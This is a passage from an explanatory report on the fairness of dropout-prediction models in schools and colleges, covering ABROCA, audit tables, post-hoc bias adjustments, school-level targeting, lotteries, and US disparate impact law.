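Researchers who study predictions in education often use a measure called ABROCA, the absolute area between two groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the AUC. ABROCA is:

∫ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

with t running from 0 to 1. It can find differences that the AUC misses. Suppose a model is better at identifying the very highest-risk students in one group, and better at separating medium from low risk in the other. The two curves cross, and the AUCs may be equal, but there is still an area between the curves.

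Because ABROCA adds up absolute differences, random variation can't cancel out. It can only make the measure larger. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) reports simulations in which the model had the same true AUC in both groups:

| Students in the test data | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

A college that tests a perfectly fair model on 100 students will find an ABROCA of at least 0.08 about half the time. Comparing a small college's ABROCA with a large one's is therefore misleading, and so is calling a model unfair whenever its ABROCA exceeds a fixed limit.

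According to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), standard significance tests don't solve the problem because ABROCA doesn't follow any standard statistical distribution. The paper recommends a randomisation test instead, in which the auditor shuffles the group labels among the students, recalculates ABROCA, and repeats this many times. If the real value is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

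Even a reliable ABROCA doesn't show which group the model serves worse, or whether the difference occurs near the cut-off a school uses. ABROCA covers every cut-off, including one that would flag nearly everybody, but a school with 150 places needs to know about errors near the 150th student on its list.

### When the categories are wrong

Researchers often merge groups to get larger samples. *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (2024) compares white students with everyone else, and *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* compares white and Asian students, as one group, with Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

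Merging groups is reasonable if the model makes similar errors for each, but it often doesn't. Among students in the national American sample discussed earlier who did not earn a degree, a model missed 73 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander students, 33 percent of Black students and 28 percent of Hispanic students. If a researcher merged equal numbers of these students from each group, the false negative rate for "non-white" students would be 45 percent, which is not close to the rate for any of the three. The model missed 65 percent of white students who did not earn a degree, so the merged rate would also hide that it missed Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than white students.

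The same label can also cover different groups of students at different universities. At one university that Gardner and colleagues studied, about nine in ten underrepresented minority students were Hispanic, while at another fewer than half were. The students outside this category were mostly Asian at the first university and mostly white at the second.

Some students have no usable gender category. The "gender unknown" group, 154 of the Ontario college's 168,550 records, combines non-binary students with students whose gender wasn't recorded. It's impossible to tell from the data whether the model's high false positive rate for this group affects all of these students or only some. Gardner and colleagues left similar students out of their comparison because it was unclear how the universities had collected the gender data.

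Missing information can also affect much larger groups. Only 47 percent of students at the Ontario college had a record of whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues didn't compare errors by that trait. Suppose 100 first-generation students drop out, the college's records identify 47 of them, and the model misses 19 of those 47, or 40 percent. If it misses none of the other 53, the miss rate for all 100 is 19 percent. If it misses all 53, the rate is 72 percent. The true figure is probably less extreme, but students who don't answer such questions may well differ from those who do. An audit should therefore show them in a separate row instead of leaving them out.

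Privacy rules also create gaps in published error rates. An agency that withholds figures for small groups, as Wisconsin did, often has to hide a second group, because readers could otherwise subtract the published groups from the total. If 12 Black girls drop out in each of 50 districts, each district may be unable to publish a false negative rate for them, even though the state has records of all 600. The state could combine the records internally and publish only the statewide rate. A district could combine several years of records if the model had not changed much.

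Collecting more data about minority students would make audits more precise, but Choi and colleagues caution that it can increase surveillance of people who have historical reasons to distrust institutions. A college that asks students about disability or gender identity should be able to tell them how it will use their answers.

### What an audit table should report

The next table shows a useful format, with invented numbers for a district where 306 students dropped out. Each error rate is shown with its counts and a 95 percent interval. The last column compares students whose scores were close to a cut-off of 30 percent.

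| Group | Dropouts missed | Graduates flagged | Dropout rate of students scored 25–35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black girls | 18 of 30: 60% (42–75) | 27 of 270: 10% (7–14) | 16 of 40: 40% |
| Black boys | 10 of 50: 20% (11–33) | 50 of 250: 20% (15–25) | 15 of 50: 30% |
| White girls | 36 of 90: 40% (30–50) | 91 of 910: 10% (8–12) | 30 of 100: 30% |
| White boys | 52 of 130: 40% (32–49) | 87 of 870: 10% (8–12) | 33 of 110: 30% |
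| Race or gender not recorded | 4 of 6: 67% (30–90) | 6 of 34: 18% (8–33) | 2 of 5: 40% |

The model missed 35 percent of Black dropouts and 40 percent of white ones, so by race alone it looks slightly better at finding Black students who need help. In the full table, this is true only of boys. The intervals for Black girls and Black boys don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

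One possible reason is that the model underestimates Black girls' risk. The last column shows that those near the cut-off dropped out more often than their scores predicted. But the 40 percent figure is based on only 40 students and has an interval of roughly 26 to 55 percent, so the district should check the next year's students before drawing a conclusion. The table should also state which years it covers, whether the district chose the groups in advance, and how many other groups it examined. If the students had already received help, some of the model's correct flags may look like errors.

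The bottom row has too few students to support a statistical conclusion, but district staff could still read the files of the four students the model missed and, where possible, talk to them. They might find that all four had transferred mid-year and that the system had no attendance records from their previous schools. This wouldn't show how common the problem is, but the district could fix it without waiting for hundreds more students to drop out.

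Colleges can also interview students to learn what error rates don't measure. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show how students experience being flagged as at risk. A college with four Native American students has too few to calculate a reliable false negative rate for them, but it can ask all four whether anyone offered them help and whether it was useful.

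## Can adjusting the scores make support more equal?

Adjusting the scores can make support more equal on one measure at a time. A school with a fixed number of support places can divide them so that it reaches about the same share of each group's future dropouts, and in El Salvador this barely reduced accuracy. But when researchers tested six general-purpose methods on an Ontario college's records, one hid thousands of struggling students from advisers, and two removed flags from the group the system already missed more often. The results differ mainly because the methods equalise different things and don't all keep the number of flagged students constant.

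### Where a school can intervene

| What changes | Example | Does it require access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and outcome | Stop counting transfers as dropouts, or give some students' records more weight | Yes |
| Training | Penalise the model if it misses more dropouts in one group than in another | Yes |
| Scores | Replace each score with the actual dropout rate of earlier students from the same group with that score | No |
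| Cut-offs | Use a different cut-off, or reserve a number of places, for each group | No |

Post-hoc adjustments are changes a school makes to scores or cut-offs after the model is finished. New cut-offs only change which students get help. They don't make the model better at predicting which students will drop out, whereas better data can remove a cause of the errors.

### Separate cut-offs, step by step

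Rodolfa and colleagues divide a fixed number of places between groups as follows:

1. Take an earlier cohort whose outcomes are known, and rank the students in each group by risk score.
2. Go down each group's list and record, at every student, the share of the group's dropouts reached so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share, lowest first, and stop when all the places are full.
4. Count how many places each group received.
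5. Give each group that number of places in the new cohort, starting with its highest scores.

The procedure carries over numbers of places instead of cut-off scores because scores drift from year to year, and a fixed cut-off could list more students than the staff can support.

In the invented school with 150 places, the procedure would move 23 of the places that Model 1 gave to group B over to group A. Suppose this puts the risk cut-off at 20 percent for A and 50 percent for B. A student in A with a 35 percent risk then gets a place, while a student in B with the same risk doesn't. If the scores are accurate, the student in B is denied a place because of their group, which may also be unlawful when the groups are racial.

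If the scores are inaccurate for one group, separate cut-offs can treat students at equal risk equally. In Wisconsin, white students with a score of about 35 and non-white students with a score close to 60 had the same 80 percent chance of graduating on time. Recalibrating the scores by group would change both to 80, and the school could then use one cut-off for everyone. This would have the same effect as using separate cut-offs on the original scores. A school therefore has to check what its scores mean for each group before it can tell whether separate cut-offs would make support more or less fair.

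*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises proofs that separate cut-offs for each group are also the most accurate way for a school to equalise flag rates, false positive rates or false negative rates. Equalising precision can require a stranger rule, such as flagging the students *below* a certain score in one group. Equalising both error rates at once can require flagging some students at random.

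### Why it cost so little in El Salvador

Rodolfa and colleagues used their procedure to compare students who were unusually old for their grade with everyone else. They set the number of places for each group using one year's students and tested the result on a later year's. The large gap between the two groups in the share of dropouts reached was mostly gone, and precision among the 10,000 selected students changed by less than one percentage point. They had only a few yearly cohorts, so they can't rule out a somewhat larger loss of precision.

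The adjustment had little effect on how many future dropouts got support, partly because places were so scarce. With 10,000 places and about 75,000 future dropouts, the students just below the cut-off were probably almost as likely to leave as the students they replaced just above it. In the invented school, which has more places than future dropouts, the same adjustment means that about five fewer future dropouts get support. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where places are plentiful, or where the records predict dropout much less well for one group.

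### Changing the data or the training

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tested other corrections on the El Salvador data and on three other problems: mental health outreach, housing inspections and school crowdfunding. These included six ways of resampling the training data, such as using equal numbers of students from each group. Many of the six narrowed the gap in El Salvador and in crowdfunding, but none removed it in mental health outreach or housing inspections, and nothing indicated in advance which would work.

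They also trained models under a constraint:

minimise L(θ) subject to |FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ 0.0001

L(θ) measures the model's prediction errors with internal settings θ, and FNR₁ and FNR₂ are the two groups' false negative rates. In El Salvador, training with this constraint widened the gap. The constraint equalises the rates at training's built-in cut-off of about 50 percent, but the ministry's list would include only the top 3 percent of students. Error rates that are equal at one cut-off can be very different at another. Lamba and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between the method and the task, not as evidence against training-time corrections in general.

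Training a separate model for each group worked only when each group also had its own cut-off, and it was no more accurate than one model with separate cut-offs. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 review, similarly describes research on dropout prediction in which training separate models and adding copies of minority students' records failed to reduce bias and sometimes made it worse.

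Reweighting, which gives some records more influence in training, can also help one group while harming another. In simulations for *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting lowered the false negative rate for groups in which the predicted event was less common, by as much as 11 percentage points for small groups. For groups in which the event was more common, it raised the rate by about 4 to 6 points. If the event is dropping out, a college that reweights its data could miss more students from the groups that drop out most.

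Gándara and colleagues had better results with training-time corrections. Besides reweighting, which barely helped, they tested three methods on their national sample of American students:

- Disparate impact remover changes the inputs so that they reveal less about a student's race. It narrowed the gaps for Black students most.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model repeatedly, changing the weights on the training records each time to reduce unfairness. It narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's fairness measures, and was the most effective method overall.
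- Meta-fair classifier searches for the best model that satisfies chosen fairness limits. It reduced the gaps in error rates and missed fewer white students who didn't earn a degree.

None of the methods removed the gaps. The first two lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percent, while the meta-fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. Such a large gain is surprising for a method that adds restrictions without adding data, so other researchers should replicate it before colleges rely on it. The classifier's results also varied more from one split of the data to another.

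Gándara and colleagues left out adjustments made after training, which they considered often less effective and more controversial. Lamba and colleagues found such adjustments the most reliable, but their task was to fill a fixed number of places. Gándara and colleagues were classifying every student as likely to succeed or fail, a task for which corrections made during training are better suited.

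### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can do when it can't change the model. They trained their replica of the Ontario college's system on half of its 168,550 student records, then made every adjustment without inspecting or retraining the replica. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate the scores and configure the adjustments, and the rest to test them.

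The six methods work as follows:

- GetFair looks for a single new cut-off for everyone that balances fairness against accuracy.
- Decoupled classifiers rescale the scores separately for each group.
- Reject option changes the labels of borderline students, those with a risk between 40 and 60 percent, according to their group.
- Modification with bias scores reverses the predictions it estimates to be most biased, until a chosen gap is small enough.
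- Bias mitigation estimates how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some of the predictions that would change most. It needs the college's own records to build a substitute model for this.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction gives each group its own cut-off so that it flags the same share of every group.

The researchers applied each method separately to age, gender and residency. The table shows the percentage of future dropouts missed, where "dropout" means anyone who did not finish on time. The columns for all students flagged are calculated from the published rates.

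| Method | Women missed | Men missed | All students flagged (gender) | International missed | Domestic missed | All students flagged (residency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56% | 41% | 18% | 56% | 44% | 18% |
| GetFair | 61% | 45% | 15% | 56% | 50% | 15% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 56% | 41% | 18% | 56% | 44% | 18% |
| Reject option | 50% | 34% | 22% | 58% | 38% | 20% |
| Modification with bias scores | 84% | 73% | 6% | 55% | 44% | 18% |
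| Bias mitigation | 56% | 41% | 18% | 77% | 44% | 16% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 12% | 12% | 52% | 9% | 16% | 54% |

Modification with bias scores did the most damage when applied by gender. It equalised false positive rates by removing 4,842 students from the list, which lowered the rates to almost zero for everyone. But about 3,400 of those students did not finish on time, so the share of dropouts missed rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men.

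Before the adjustment, the false positive rates for men and women were 3.5 points apart, already within the method's limit of 5 points. The method probably adjusted the scores because of the tiny "gender unknown" group, in which the replica had wrongly flagged a third of the graduates. If so, a gap affecting a few dozen students led the method to take thousands of others off the list. When the researchers applied the same limit to residency, the method could meet it only by flagging everyone, so they had to relax the limit.

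Group-balanced conformal prediction missed far fewer dropouts, but only because it flagged about half of all students, including 37 percent of domestic and 50 percent of international students who finished on time. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. But the researchers chose the target of one half. A target of 18 percent would have kept the list at its original length, but it would have replaced some domestic students on the list with international students, who drop out about half as often.

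The other methods made smaller changes. GetFair raised everyone's cut-off slightly, and decoupled classifiers reproduced the original flags almost exactly. Reject option missed fewer men and women, mainly because it flagged more people.

### When the smaller group isn't the disadvantaged one

Reject option and bias mitigation both require specifying which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues assumed it was the smallest group, which for residency meant international students. They also treated not being flagged as the favourable result, which makes sense if a flag leads to rejection but not if it leads to tutoring.

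Bias mitigation therefore removed 706 international students from the list and changed no domestic student's label. About 580 of the 706 did not finish on time. The replica had already missed a larger share of international dropouts than of domestic ones, and mitigation raised the international share from 56 to 77 percent. Twenty runs with different random starting points all gave the same result.

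The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. That group was domestic students.

| Reject option, by residency | International missed | Domestic missed | International flagged | Domestic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56% | 44% | 8% | 24% |
| Smallest group counts as disadvantaged | 58% | 38% | 8% | 29% |
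| Most-flagged group counts as disadvantaged | 46% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

The new rule brought flag rates closer together and found more of the international students who needed help. But it missed about 510 more domestic dropouts and only about 280 fewer international ones, partly because its list was about 300 students shorter. Bias mitigation changed no labels under the new rule, because it was designed to correct only a numerical minority.

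McConvey and colleagues stress that neither rule shows who is really disadvantaged. A low predicted success rate can reflect a real difference in risk, and a college would have to decide with its students and staff what an adjustment is meant to correct.

### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the fairness figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They don't mean that anyone intends to deceive, and they don't apply the term to methods that change almost nothing, because those don't improve the figures.

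Modification with bias scores is their clearest example. A dashboard would show nearly equal false positive rates for men and women and a smaller gap in missed dropouts. But the method missed many more dropouts of both sexes, and the gap fell from 15 to 10 points because the share of dropouts missed rose more for men. The list of flagged students also shrank from about 7,450 to 2,600, so advisers with time to help more students would not have known whom to call.

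A college can guard against this by keeping the number of flagged students fixed and comparing how many dropouts it misses in each group before and after an adjustment. If it misses fewer in one group, it can see how many more it misses in the other.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers one college and has no data on race. The researchers simulated the vendor's control over the model, and nobody knows whether the replica's predictions match those of the real system. They adjusted for one trait at a time, which could have made errors worse for a combined group, such as older international women. They also had to adapt several methods, and some of the failures came from those adaptations. Conformal prediction, for example, was not designed to equalise flag rates. A seventh method was unusable because it could compare only two groups and a full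 run would have taken months.

### Why the results differ

The Ontario test doesn't contradict the result from El Salvador, because none of the six methods followed the procedure Rodolfa and colleagues used. They chose one measure, the share of future dropouts reached, because flagged students were supposed to receive help. They also kept the number of places fixed, so the fairness figures could not be improved by shortening or lengthening the list. An Ontario college could use the same procedure without access to the model's inner workings, since it requires only scores, group labels and earlier outcomes.

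Some results look better because they use a different measure. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues used a method by Pleiss and colleagues that equalises the average risk score of students who stay, while keeping the scores calibrated within each group. For most of the traits they examined, the two groups' averages became nearly equal. But the method achieves this by replacing the scores of randomly selected students in one group with that group's average. This discards information about those students, so an adviser using the scores would be less able to tell which of them needed help.

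Outside education too, adjustments that help one group commonly make predictions worse for another. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested reweighting, a correction applied during training, and separate cut-offs on models that predict which patients will leave treatment for opioid addiction. All three methods narrowed the gaps between groups, but often by raising the error rate for at least one group.

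Corrections that add information can reduce errors for one group without increasing them for another. Bird and colleagues, for example, suggest collecting extra data on new students. A college that buys its system usually can't make these corrections by itself.

### What a college can do with a purchased system

Contracts generally let a college control the data it sends to the vendor and how it uses the scores. The vendor decides which inputs to use, what counts as success and what the model is trained to optimise. Software that builds models automatically can be almost as restrictive. At the Ontario college, staff could add new data but could not adjust the algorithm the software had selected.

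Purchasing rules often make this worse. McConvey and colleagues note that governments wrote many of these rules for ordinary goods and services. Cheap subscriptions, donated software and new features in existing products can avoid review. Vendors may also refuse to explain a model by claiming it is a trade secret.

McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts require openness about training data and inputs, regular audits shared with student representatives, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to retrain the model. They also discuss testing for bias before a system is used. The table adds access to the full scores, which a college needs for most of the tests and adjustments described here.

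| Contract term | What it would let the college do |
|---|---|
| Access to every student's score, not only the labels | Check calibration by group, recalibrate, and divide places itself |
| A description of the training data, inputs and outcome | Find out whether some groups were scarce in training, or transfers counted as dropouts |
| A test on the college's own past students before use | Reject or change the system before advisers rely on it |
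| Regular audits | Notice when errors change as the student body changes |
| A right to have the model retrained | Correct the data or outcome instead of only moving cut-offs |
| Remedies when gaps exceed a limit | Make the vendor bear some of the cost of fixing them |

These terms are difficult to get because a few large companies dominate the market, which leaves a single college little bargaining power, and many colleges lack the staff to judge a vendor's claims. Audit rights can be useless if the vendor doesn't cooperate or nobody at the college can interpret the results. Access to scores is probably the easiest term to use, because the college can compare the scores with its own records of which students finished.

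If a contract only limits the gap between men's and women's false positive rates, a vendor could comply by flagging almost nobody. The contract should therefore also set how many students the system flags and limit the share of dropouts it may miss in each group.

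## Would it be better to support whole schools, or everyone?

All the adjustments so far rely on scoring individual students. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could instead direct help to the schools and districts where many students drop out. In their data, the students reached this way are at nearly as much risk as those identified by individual scores. But this approach misses struggling students in successful schools, and staff in the chosen schools still have to decide whom to help.

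### The argument for choosing schools

The researchers trained two models on the records of about 160,000 Wisconsin eighth-graders and tested them on another 40,000. One model used everything available about each student. The other used only facts about the student's surroundings, such as the school's average test scores and attendance, the district's spending per student, and local incomes, so it gave classmates the same score. The table compares the 11 percent of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate on time, the same share that Wisconsin labelled red.

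| | Model with all data | Model with surroundings only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the state average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The argument starts from the finding that individual data added little once a model included information about a student's surroundings. Adding individual data reduced the average squared error by about 10 percent and raised the AUC by 0.08, from roughly 0.80. In most schools, the full model gave nearly all students about the same chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues attribute this to segregation, because students at the same Wisconsin school tend to have similar incomes and test scores. It is probably also because almost everyone graduates in most of these schools, which leaves little variation to predict.

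If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it can have its full effect on anyone whose chance is below 95 percent. A program can therefore choose any students who are not almost certain to graduate, even if they are not at the highest risk. Everyone on the school-based list qualifies, since none of them had a predicted chance above 85 percent under the full model. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that helping these students would produce as many extra graduates as helping those at the highest individual risk. They find this for any effect up to 12 points, the top of their estimated range for Wisconsin's red label.

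They also point to five high schools, out of more than 500, that account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. About 70 percent of students at these schools graduate on time. Over two thirds are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Raising the five schools' graduation rate to the state average of 90 percent would prevent two thirds of their dropouts, or about 7 percent of the state's. That is a large reduction from only five schools, but the other 90 percent of the state's dropouts attend other schools.

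Supporting whole schools makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes and better buildings. It can also start when children first enrol, long before they have grades or absences to analyse, and it doesn't label individual students. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told García Mathewson that using aggregate data where possible would help protect students' privacy.

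### How much depends on the assumptions

In the test data, each list would contain about 4,400 students. About 1,720 of those chosen using all the data would not graduate on time, compared with about 1,410 of those chosen by surroundings. If help adds 5 percentage points to each student's chance of graduating on time, either list would produce about 220 more on-time graduates. If help instead prevents one in eight failures to graduate on time, regardless of the student, the list based on all the data would produce about 215 more and the list based on surroundings about 176.

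Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to expect a larger effect on the first group. They think the second group may respond better, because its attendance and test scores are closer to what graduation requires. Only a trial could settle this, but its estimates might not have to be precise. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that very rough estimates of how much each unit, such as a school, would benefit can be enough to divide resources almost ideally.

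The argument also depends on segregation. Perdomo and colleagues think it may hold in similar Midwestern states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying it to places like New York City without further research. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare paying for predictions to help the worst-off individuals with giving the money to the worst-off schools and letting staff there distribute it. They find that individual prediction works better only when schools differ little from one another and the budget is large.

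They illustrated this with census data on school districts, using family income as a stand-in for students' welfare. Choosing districts worked better in greater Los Angeles and New York State, while choosing individuals worked better in Utah, where inequality between the selected districts was about a quarter of New York's. But they assumed that prediction would use 20 percent of the budget. Wisconsin calculated its scores from records that schools already had to report, so dropping the scores might save much less.

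Evidence from housing, however, favours targeting individual properties over covering whole neighbourhoods. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared two ways of sending outreach workers to tenants at risk of eviction in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Workers could visit every property in the worst neighbourhoods or only properties that a model rated high-risk. In one scenario for St. Louis County, covering whole neighbourhoods would prevent 12 evictions, while targeting high-risk properties would prevent 67 at the same cost.

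Some of this gap may not carry over to schools. The workers in the neighbourhood approach knocked on every door, whereas teachers know their students and can skip those who are doing well. Mashiat and colleagues also assumed that a visit cuts a household's risk by 30 percent, so visits do the most good where risk is highest. Perdomo and colleagues assumed that everyone benefits equally, which removes that advantage. Still, the St. Louis results show that a segregated area can have many high-risk people outside its worst neighbourhoods.

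### Students at risk in successful schools

The next table describes two invented high schools. The state has enough money to help 500 students and gives all of it to North, where 30 percent of students will drop out, rather than West, where 7 percent will.

| | North, minority | North, white | West, minority | West, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Would drop out | 120 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
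| Dropouts offered help | 120 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Minority students at West are at exactly the same risk as students at North, but none of them gets help. An audit by race alone would not reveal this, because it would show that the state missed 11 percent of minority dropouts and 38 percent of white ones, which looks favourable to minority students. A calibration check could miss it too. A model that gives each student their school's average risk would predict an overall dropout rate of 27 percent for minority students, close to their actual rate of 30 percent.

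Leaving these students out doesn't help the state reach more future dropouts either. Moving 50 places from randomly chosen students at North to the 50 minority students at West would reach 15 more future dropouts at West and 15 fewer at North. A state could avoid the problem by giving North most of the money but reserving some places for students elsewhere whose own grades or attendance show that they are in trouble.

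Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal disadvantages struggling students in successful districts. About 10 percent of their test students, some 4,000, were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Nearly as many students were left off in this way as were on the list. The researchers reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether staff notice and help such students, or do so equally across races.

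Choosing whole districts instead of schools would create further errors. Falk (2026) reports that 72 percent of Milwaukee's students graduated in four years in 2024–25, well below the statewide rate. But two Milwaukee schools, Golda Meir and Ronald Reagan, had rates of 99 percent, according to a district announcement published by Urban Milwaukee. Dividing money equally among the city's students would give these two schools the same amount per student as the schools with the most dropouts.

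### A better model or more places?

Money spent on predicting who needs help can't also pay for helping them. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two uses with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more places / gain from slightly better prediction

In the simplest version of Perdomo's mathematical model, the ratio is roughly γ/α, where α is the share of people a program can serve and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefits that the predictions explain. The ratio rises as places become scarcer, so an extra place is worth more compared with a better model. Better predictions only improve the choice of who gets the existing places, while additional places help people who would otherwise get nothing.

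Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, asked the same question about programs that try to find the people in greatest need. They found that better prediction is worth more than extra capacity mainly when a model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes or almost all of it. Most real models fall in between, including theirs, which explained 15 percent of the variation in how long German jobseekers stayed unemployed. Serving 10 percent of jobseekers would reach 28 percent of those who became long-term unemployed, and serving 25 percent would reach 56 percent.

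Their formula for outcomes that follow a bell curve can be applied to a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, 150 of whom are at risk.

| | Places | Variation explained | At-risk students reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 100 | 15% | 35 |
| Better model | 100 | 25% | 43 |
| More places | 200 | 15% | 60 |

The better model reaches 8 more students at risk, and the extra places reach 25 more. If 100 places cost $100,000 a year, the better model is worth choosing only if it costs less than about $31,000 a year. It may cost less than that if the school already has the data, but probably not if the school has to survey every family.

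The answer also depends on the program's goal. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash transfer program in Ethiopia, where surveying a household cost about $13 and a transfer was $100. When they measured success by the number of poor households reached, it made sense to expand surveys and transfers together. When they gave more weight to the very poorest, most of the initial budget had to go to surveys. A school that cares most about students at extreme risk similarly has more reason to pay for better information.

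These calculations don't measure gaps between groups. More places would help some students whom a model ranks too low, but would not correct their ranking. Where short records are part of the problem, as in Virginia, better data might do more to close the gap than a modest increase in places.

### Checklists, advising for everyone, and lotteries

A school can also choose students without a complex model. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compared their complex model with a decision tree that used at most four questions per person and fitted on one sheet of paper. The tree identified only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the jobseekers in greatest need. The 2026 study of German jobseekers found that data on their past dealings with the employment agency was enough to provide most of the benefit of prediction.

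Schools have similar rules. In Wisconsin, Madison Metropolitan School District's *Ninth Grade On Track* tells families that students are on track if they attend at least 90 percent of the time and have no more than two Fs, and that on-track ninth-graders are twice as likely as others to graduate in four years. Such a rule costs almost nothing, and students can see what they need to change. But staff have to wait until a student has missed school or failed courses, whereas Wisconsin's scores were available before students started high school. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that waiting can do harm even if it makes predictions more accurate.

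A checklist doesn't remove the shortage of places either. According to the To&Through Project's *2025 High School Milestones for Chicago Public Schools*, 86 percent of the city's 24,716 new ninth-graders were on track in 2024–25, and about 3,500 were not. The To&Through Project's *Ninth Grade On-Track* (2025) notes that each Chicago school decides how to support its students, so two students with the same grades may get different help.

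Schools could also advise every student. Milwaukee Public Schools (2024) lists academic and career planning conferences for all students in grades 5, 7, 9 and 11. These conversations can uncover problems that appear in no record, and the school doesn't have to label anyone as at risk to offer them. But each student gets less time. Half an hour with each of 1,000 students takes 500 hours, enough to give 100 students five hours each. Short meetings could still help find students who need more time, but the school would then have to choose among them.

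Letting students refer themselves is cheaper and respects their judgment of what they need. But it works badly for students who don't ask for help, as the low take-up of free online tutoring at the Aspire schools showed. Self-referral is therefore more useful alongside other methods, as a way to reach students whom a model or teacher has overlooked.

Lotteries make the most sense when a school can't tell who would benefit most. Perdomo's model compares a lottery with perfect predictions of each student's benefit. Suppose a program has places for 10 percent of students and raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points on average. If the benefit varies little between students, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a lottery achieves 85 percent of the gain that perfect predictions would. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it achieves only 36 percent.

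A school could limit the lottery to students near the cut-off. With 150 places, it might give 100 to the students with the highest risk scores and draw the other 50 from the next 100 on the list. A small error that lowers one group's scores would then matter less, because everyone in the draw has the same chance, though a large error could still keep students out of the draw.

The draw would also work as a randomised trial, since the winners and losers differ only by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 60 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 350 students in each group. One school with 50 winners a year would take seven years to reach that number, but seven such schools could reach it with one year's students.

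### What individual scores can still add

School-level targeting helps a state decide where to send money, but a counsellor at North still has to decide which students to call first. If North has 50 tutoring places and 150 future dropouts, someone has to choose which students get a place. A risk score costs little to produce once the records exist, and it covers students who never ask for help and whose teachers haven't noticed a problem.

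Without scores, the choice of whom to help depends more on staff. Shirali and colleagues assume that staff can mostly avoid helping the students who need it least. In their example, a school with 100 students helps 75 of them, at most 10 of them from the best-off quarter. Up to 10 students outside that quarter would then get no help, and all 10 could be Black without violating the assumption.

Human referral also has strengths, since the advisers at Georgia State University often seemed to act on information that an algorithm lacked. But Mia Townsend's counsellor may have underestimated her when it came to advanced courses, and a counsellor who does that might also misjudge who needs a tutor. One student's experience doesn't show how common such mistakes are, or whether counsellors make them more often than models do.

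Clune and Knowles found that Wisconsin's list of at-risk students often differed from a school's own, but this doesn't show which list is more accurate or fairer. A district could find out by asking teachers to name the students they are worried about before they see any scores. It could then compare how many future dropouts in each racial group were missing from the teachers' list and from a model's list of the same length. If each list includes future dropouts missing from the other, the district could keep both and have a counsellor review every student who appears on only one.

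## What does the law require of schools that use these predictions?

US federal law sets no limit on how often dropout predictions may be wrong or how much their errors may differ between racial groups. Until July 2026, the Education Department could make a school justify a system that disproportionately harmed one racial group, even if nobody intended the harm. The department has since removed the rule that allowed this. Schools still may not discriminate intentionally, and a school that takes students' race into account to close a racial gap could face a discrimination claim.

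### Title VI and the disparate impact test

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any program that receives federal money. That covers public schools and nearly all colleges. The law leaves the detailed rules to federal agencies, and the first set, issued in 1964, covered practices with a discriminatory "effect".

The best-known application of this idea is an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose job requirements excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, the requirements were not significantly related to doing the job well. Under the ruling, an employer could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

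The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights applied a similar test to schools. It had three steps:

1. Does a neutral policy disproportionately harm students of one race or national origin?
2. If so, does the school need the policy to achieve a legitimate educational goal?
3. Could the school achieve that goal in a less discriminatory way?

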